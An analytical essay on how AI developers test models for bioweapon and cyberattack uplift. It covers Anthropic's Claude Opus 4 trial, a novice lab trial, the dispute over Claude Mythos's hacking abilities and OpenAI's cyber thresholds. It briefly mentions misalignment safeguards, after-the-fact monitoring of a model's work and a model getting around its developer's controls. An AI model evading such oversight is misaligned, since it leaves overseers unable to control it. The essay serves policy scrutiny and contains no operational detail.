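Anthropic ran its trial while testing Claude Opus 4 and published the results in the model's system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

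| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had two limits for interpreting these numbers. An uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. But if scores cannot exceed 100%, a control group that averages 25% makes a fivefold uplift impossible:

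highest possible uplift = 100% ÷ 25% = 4

Even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, their score would have fallen short of the danger limit, which was set as a multiple of the control group's score. The limit could have been reached only if the control group had scored 20% or less. A company can make this mistake innocently if it fixes the multiple before it knows how well the control group will do.

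Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out the problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They allowed that the scale might go above 100%, since Anthropic had not specified its range. Anthropic had also given an alternative danger limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because adding 80 points to the control group's 25% gives 105%. Epoch AI suggested that raw uplift might instead mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score. In that case the two limits are equivalent, because when the assisted group scores five times as much as the controls, the gain is four-fifths of its score.

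The measured uplift of 2.53 was below the lower limit of 2.8, so taken literally, the trial put Claude Opus 4 on the acceptable side. But Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which was sensible with groups this small. If the plus-or-minus figures mark the plausible range of each average, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

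Results on the other tests were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tests, for which Anthropic had set 0.80 as a sign of dangerous ability. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the limit of 27. Outside experts found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described performance with the model as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models.

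Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards and might remove them if further study showed that it did not. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or had not yet been shown to be sufficiently far below it. Under this rule-out standard, the inconclusive trial led to more protection.

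Ho and Berg thought the decision was "largely justified", although they found the evidence poor. They looked at eight companies and mostly had to trust what the companies reported. Anthropic had disclosed more than the others. It kept its grading rubric private, which may be necessary because a rubric for a good weapons plan could help someone write one. But publishing the highest possible score would hardly help an attacker.

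They also found what looks like a mistake in the other direction. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores can no longer be used to tell them apart. Anthropic called a virology test saturated because its models had passed the expert average of 22.1%. But the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

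Anthropic deserves credit for its caution, which its published limits did not require. A company that wanted to release the same model without new safeguards could have truthfully said that the model's result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The strongest objection to all these trials was that writing about biology is different from doing it. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could outperform 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But as the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) explains, it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. One of METR's researchers helped lead a trial to find out.

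*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, which resembled steps in making a virus but used harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

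The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also reported several secondary results, most of which favoured the AI group:

- In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. This narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% and was significant.
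- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome because Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 22 steps are also not independent evidence, since someone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones. Still, the results make a modest benefit more likely than not.

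The AI group had trouble getting good help. Models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have done better, which is another example of the elicitation problem. But participants had one advantage over an attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials.

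The trial gave each side some support. People who doubt the danger can cite the main result and the conclusion by Hong and colleagues that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are in a laboratory. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reported no significant advantage on the core tasks in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but emphasised the positive trend. Others who worry about catastrophic risk replied that novices were the wrong people to study, because a model will probably make trained biologists more dangerous before it does the same for beginners.

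In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that, on tasks done entirely on computers, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of tasks with an expert comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The two papers are compatible, since a model can be excellent at answering questions and still help little with hands-on work. But a company or campaign group that cited only one of them would be practising selective sharing, even if every number it gave was correct.

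The trial by Hong and colleagues was harder to skew toward a preferred result. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and the statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and they published their code. They lowered the passing mark for one task after the trial, but before they knew the groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, was one of three funders, and employees of several AI companies helped with design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design. Industry funding is still a reason to check the work, and outsiders can do so using the registered plans and published code.

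### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Even if AI had doubled the novices' chance of success, the trial would probably have found no significant difference, because so few people finished the core tasks. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6%, the confidence interval allows a rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%, so the result is consistent with AI having no effect and also with it helping a great deal.

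Hong and colleagues had planned for more successes, choosing the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) were also too optimistic about the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 of them, taken before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed forecast that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

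A standard approximation shows what a trial of this size can detect. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without AI, *p*₂ the rate with AI and *n* the number of people in each group. For 80% statistical power, the difference must be about

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = 2.8 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% power. With 76 people per group and 5% success without AI, *p*₂ is roughly 19%, so the trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI nearly quadrupled the success rate. It would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 430 people per group.

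A developer that wanted a result of "no significant difference" could therefore run a small trial of a very hard task. It would not need to hide anything, because almost nobody in either group would succeed. Another developer might run the same trial innocently, because it was short of money.

### Ruling out a large effect

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the model makes no difference and check whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, and conclude that it is below the margin only if the data contradict that assumption. In practice, the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin. For dangerous capabilities, only the upper end matters, because the concern is that the model helps attackers.

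The table uses invented trials in which 5% of people succeed without AI and the margin is a rise of 5 percentage points.

| People per group | Success with AI | 95% interval for the rise (points) | Significant difference? | Rise of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 5% | −7 to +7 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 5% | −1.4 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 8% | +1.5 to +4.5 | Yes | Yes |

The first two trials get the same result on the ordinary test, but only the larger one is reassuring. The third trial's result sounds alarming, even though the trial shows that the effect is smaller than the size the researchers had decided to worry about.

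The trial by Hong and colleagues had an upper limit of 2.62, so it can rule out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. It also narrowly passes with a margin of 2.8, which Anthropic treated as acceptable for Claude Opus 4. But researchers have to fix the margin in advance, because anyone who proposes one now already knows which verdict it will produce. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement, not to rule one out. They also warned against using the result to estimate the worst that AI could do, partly because better models and tools had appeared since the summer of 2025.

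A developer that has to pass an equivalence test before going without safeguards gains nothing from a small trial with wide confidence intervals. But the test requires a large trial. In the invented example, a trial would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out the 5-point rise when AI has no effect. That is four times the size of the largest laboratory trial so far.

A developer could also abuse the test in either direction. It could choose a margin so wide that almost any model passes. Or, to make its model seem powerful, it could run a tiny trial and announce that it could not rule out the danger. Readers can spot both if the developer publishes the margin, the reason for it and the number of participants. Justifying the margin is hard because there is no statistical way to decide how much extra risk is tolerable.

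### Known and novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but still put protections in place against both kinds of risk.

Helping people make known weapons and helping experts devise new ones are separate dangers that need different evidence. A trial with undergraduates may provide some evidence about the first, but very little about the second. Expert trials are harder to run because there are fewer experts and their time costs more. A complete test of the highest threshold would require designing and making a new weapon, which no responsible developer would do.

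This makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion to defend. To show that a model has reached CB-2, a developer needs evidence that it could help with nearly the whole process, but to conclude that it hasn't, the developer can point to a single step where the model failed or the evidence is missing. This imbalance exists even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's extra protections for Mythos 5 reduce the danger, but they are voluntary, and Anthropic could drop them without having to show that anything had changed.

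One proposal is to keep the two thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern a particular obstacle to making a weapon and depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves people in an uplift trial or how often a human has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to what happens at each level. Once a model reached a level, the developer would have to justify *not* adding safeguards.

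The trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive about whether AI helps novices complete the whole sequence, but it found that novices with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. That result could have been compared with a warning level for time saved. Biologists would have to agree beforehand on whether saving six days on one routine task should count as a warning.

More warning levels would also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of setting off each of five independent warnings, it would set off at least one about 23% of the time. After a few false alarms, a developer would have a good argument for raising the levels, which Google's framework already allows for its alert thresholds. Requiring a second, larger trial after the first warning would remove most of the false alarms, but the safeguards would have to stay on while it ran.

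## Claude Mythos and the charge of exaggerated danger

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Several prominent security experts replied that this was advertising. Outsiders could check the claim much faster than they can check claims about biological weapons, because a model can attack software on an isolated computer without hurting anyone.

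### What Anthropic announced

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. It said the search took a few weeks and found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in another, FreeBSD. According to Anthropic, Mythos found the FreeBSD flaw and built a working attack on it without human help.

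Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, for security work only. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, lists the launch partners, which include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision to restrict Mythos was not based on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. No written capability threshold had decided the matter, so critics had no stated level to compare the model with and argued instead about the much vaguer question of whether it was a "leap".

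Outsiders also could not see most of the evidence. Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. This is responsible practice, but it meant that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws without being able to check it.

Anthropic stood to gain from being believed. The announcement promoted the model to some of the world's largest buyers of software, and the essay *Against credulous AI hype* argued that people should read such releases as advertising aimed at customers and investors. But the company also gave up general sales of its best model. Outsiders can't easily tell how large a sacrifice that was, because a model that costs a lot to run might not have earned much at first.

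In March, before the launch, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks more likely. A leaked draft blog post called the model "far ahead" of all others in cyber capabilities. The company's private and public statements therefore matched, unlike Exxon's. This is modest evidence of sincerity, because a blog post is written for the public and a company may also want to impress officials.

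### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' most cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open, the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out most of it, and the rest missed important parts or classified the code as safe.

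Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Anthropic's version of the attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos had split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but Fort did not test them.

Fort concluded that the system that targets a model's searches and checks its findings matters more than the model itself. Many cheap models searching everywhere could find more flaws than one highly capable model used only where flaws are guessed to be. If so, Anthropic was restricting something that anyone could largely assemble from available parts.

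A second argument came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", but added that the model might do better on other code.

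Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on many tests. GPT-5.5 was already public, and no cyber catastrophe had followed its release.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos's ability to find zero-days was not new, since Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 of them. On one benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but no nightmare. He recommended that people "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

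Newport's point about the 500 zero-days is good. The benchmark comparison is weaker, because a model cannot gain many points near the top of a scale. Mythos failed 16.9% of the tasks, about half the 33.4% that an earlier Anthropic model failed.

### How much the small models showed

AISLE's experiment left out the hardest part of a real search, which is finding the flawed function among many thousands. Fort gave the models the right function, and the OpenBSD prompt also included a hint about the kind of error to look for. Fort disclosed all this, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and that only its exclusivity was overstated.

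After a reader raised the issue, Fort also tested whether the models could recognise that the FreeBSD code had been fixed. Fort ran six models on the fixed version three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there.

A model can save defenders a great deal of work by raising fewer false alarms, even if it finds no additional flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them with a serious flaw. A tool that catches all five and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 200 is real. If it wrongly flags 1%, about one in 21 is real.

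The security company Semgrep tried something closer to Anthropic's procedure. According to a penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Semgrep gave older models tools and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws. None of them found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when told which function to examine. But AISLE's *System Over Model* describes an automated search built on small models that rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, though it does not claim that the search found the OpenBSD one. Semgrep's result therefore doesn't prove that older models lacked the ability, since a better search might have elicited it.

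Some people who cited AISLE made the evidence look broader than it was. Newport presented Fort's experiment and a report by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as separate findings, but a commenter pointed out that the Hugging Face executive had only been quoting Fort. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, also argued that many smaller models were just as capable. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that his main evidence was AISLE's research and that he is an adviser to AISLE. These three doubts seemed independent but depended heavily on one experiment. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, such double counting made a propagandist more effective, but it can also happen without a propagandist.

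Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, made a different objection, that Anthropic had switched off a security barrier in one of its tests. He was right that the sandbox, which confines malicious code, was absent when Mythos had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into attacks. Anthropic disclosed this in the System Card, and also that nearly every success used the same two flaws. When it removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos still did better than the older models. The test is good evidence that Mythos was better than its predecessors at building attacks, but not that it could take over an ordinary user's computer.

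### The British government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Each task required the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

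AISI also used "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. In the first test, Mythos averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way.

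In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for GPT-5.5. The table shows how many of ten attempts each model completed.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |

If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as six against three about 37% of the time with only ten attempts each. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real difference more likely, but neither test is conclusive by itself.

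AISI said its test networks had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and that it did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended ones. AISI also limited how much computing models could use, and expected them to do better with more.

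Anthropic stood to gain from a high estimate of Mythos's ability and AISLE from a low one, but AISI had no competing product to sell. It also published evidence that helped both sides. Its first results supported Anthropic's claim of an unusual advance, and its GPT-5.5 results showed that another company's public model had matched the earlier version of Mythos on the main test.

### Epoch AI's comparison

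In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw and building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both, but a model can be better at one than the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), which reaches Mythos's score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

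Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 had looked equal to Mythos. First, people were comparing it with the wrong version of Mythos. Some test results came from an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Critics who used the early results got the numbers right, but those results didn't apply to the stronger version.

Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hides a difference between the models, as AISI's tests show. On AISI's six longest individual tasks, Mythos succeeded on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth when AISI lifted the compute limit.

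Harder benchmarks later showed a gap. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Mythos gained the most serious level of control on 16 to 18 of them, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. This was much better evidence against the claim that the models were equally good at building exploits than another argument about the old scores could have been.

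The size of the advance remains uncertain. The intervals for Mythos and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the index alone does not prove that Mythos was far ahead. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some tests, and Anthropic had created one of the benchmarks on which Mythos gained most. But the lower end of the interval for Mythos is three months ahead of trend, and the AISI and ExploitBench results also suggest an unusually large advance. By June it was no longer reasonable to call Mythos an ordinary improvement at building exploits.

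### The doubt that survived

Epoch AI found much less evidence that Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was above the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos but also with a surge in spending, since Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use.

A higher count of flaws could come from a better model or a longer search, and the count alone can't show which. If each dollar spent on searching found the same number of flaws, an older model could have matched a 262% rise, or about 3.6 times as many flaws, with about 3.6 times the budget. In practice, each new flaw tends to be harder to find than the last, so the older model would probably have needed more money.

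Partners' reports have the same problem. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. It considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla had received free access to Mythos, and its developers were searching for flaws much harder than usual.

The curl scan seemed to support the sceptics, but Epoch AI and others suggested that few flaws may have remained, because curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world and other AI tools had just searched it. Later discoveries weakened this explanation. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reported that curl's maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June, one of them 25 years old. AISLE had found six of the 18. The next release came with ten more. Stenberg announced another 22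 in October in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), including one that the project rated as highly severe.

Curl therefore still had many flaws left to find when Mythos scanned it. But the Mythos result came from one scan by one person, while these discoveries came from many researchers over several months, and Stenberg did not say which tools had found the later ones. The episode counts somewhat against Mythos, but it is stronger evidence that a single scan, whatever it finds, can't support a firm conclusion.

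AISLE also used such counts in June, when it claimed a tie with Anthropic on FreeBSD, with three publicly credited vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. Fort cited a tracker run by Berkeley researchers as well, and declared it "very clear" that Mythos was not significantly better at finding zero-days than much cheaper models. These public credits are easier to check than Anthropic's thousands of undisclosed flaws. But AISLE did not show that the two companies had searched equally hard, so its comparison has the same weakness as the evidence from the rise at Anthropic's partners.

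Mythos's clearest advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time. Stenberg saw barely any false alarms among the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the curl report, although the list of "confirmed" vulnerabilities was mostly wrong. Cisco was a Glasswing partner, and its security chief, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), found that the model searched faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

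Researchers could settle the question by giving several models the same budget to search the same programs for unknown flaws. The programs' maintainers would then judge each report without knowing which model had produced it. No one in the dispute has yet run a comparable test, though it would cost less than a large biology trial.

Anthropic's April announcement opened with the thousands of flaws the model had found, but the company's emphasis has since moved towards the better-supported claim that the model can turn flaws into complete attacks. On May 22, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability had concerned them most. This may be a retreat after criticism or a more exact account of what they had thought all along. The second reading is plausible because Anthropic had included exploits in its April results.

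### Is talk of danger a business strategy?

The suspicion of Anthropic is part of a broader argument about the AI industry. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasted AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives instead draw attention to possible future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies that built these systems can control them.

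Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. European and American policy documents from before 2022 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

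This order of events fits a deliberate strategy, but a simpler explanation is that language models improved quickly during those years, which may have given people more reason to worry. Kayser-Bril does not claim to know of a secret plan, and thinks executives more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it, which they could have done while believing it.

The industry also still uses the older method. Kayser-Bril notes that in March 2026, when Meta and YouTube were in court over the charge that their products were addictive, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak. Technology companies can therefore emphasize one danger while downplaying another.

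One reply is that talk of doom seems bad for business. According to a summary of the podcast episode *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, Newport (2026) traced such talk to Silicon Valley communities that were already worried about human extinction. He thought executives were backing away from it because of coming stock market listings, hostile public opinion and more sceptical journalists. If so, the talk was not simply a way to attract investors. Newport is one of the leading sceptics about Mythos, so this is not just a defence by the industry's friends. But any retreat was partial. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recounts that in June he was criticising a new Anthropic report about AI that might build its own successors.

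Warnings can also lead to restrictions on the company that issues them. Senator Wiener cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about weapons of mass destruction as evidence for SB 1047. By June 2026 commentators were arguing about a ban on Mythos itself. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, objected that stricter rules would make it harder for startups and independent researchers to help defenders. A company that only wanted publicity would have reason to fear such restrictions. Yet if Saxe is right about who would suffer, they could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which fits the strategic argument.

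The Mythos case shows why motive is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. Anthropic stood to gain from the announcement, but outside tests confirmed an important part of it. Those results do little to support warnings about extinction, which are Kayser-Bril's real target. A test can show that a model builds better exploits than its rivals, but there is no similar test for whether AI will one day destroy civilisation.

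Newport's advice to discount companies' claims until someone verifies them was a sensible guide to what to believe in early April, when Anthropic had most of the evidence. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because cheap precautions can be worthwhile even if the danger is improbable. A bank that gave Anthropic's claim only a 10% chance of being true could reasonably have started installing security updates faster and waited for AISI's results before spending much more.

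## OpenAI's cyber thresholds from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

In 2026, OpenAI judged the cyber abilities of several models against written thresholds, which Anthropic did not do with Mythos. People still disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and much of the disagreement was about what the wording meant.

### What counts as High and Critical

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with fairly strong defenses, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

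The later disputes depended on the exact wording of the Critical threshold, which a model can meet in two ways. The first is to build exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels" "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must protect it against misuse. Before "large-scale internal deployment", it must also guard against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developers' intentions. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

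OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds", test scores that suggest a model may have reached a level, but decides the rating by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High threshold for cyber as sounding vague and the Critical one as sounding extremely high.

### The first High rating

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a high cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Anthropic had used the same standard for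 Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI relied on three tests. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. CVE-Bench measured how consistently the models exploited flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High for lack of consistency, so the passing score was apparently between its 87% and the new model's 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that gap amounts to about three successes out of 102. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

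In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, succeeded in all of them, though it ran with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of Irregular's longer, multi-stage attack challenges. OpenAI considered good results on its own three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so it could have defended a lower one.

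OpenAI's system card left open whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and posted that it was the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had established that the model reached the threshold.

### The Midas Project's complaint

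SB 53, California's disclosure law, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must not make misleading statements about whether they comply. They choose the wording of their frameworks and may change it later, so if a commitment is loosely worded, the legal duty to follow it is loose too.

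Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not seem to have applied the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already noted in its system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

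The disagreement came from a table in OpenAI's framework that describes each threshold's risk in one column and lists its safeguards in another. For High cyber ability, the risk column mentions a model that might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in this.

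OpenAI's reading is possible, since safeguards are meant to address risks and this risk involved autonomy. But Calvin's is more natural, because someone who wants to know what OpenAI promised to do will look in the column that lists what it will do. Another part of the framework, on long-range autonomy, requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities". That could mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy, so it doesn't settle the question.

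The reading mattered because OpenAI's safeguards would not have met the stricter reading. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring checked the model's work only afterwards, and that this would not have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

Even if OpenAI's reading was right, someone still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. OpenAI's system card reports that American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

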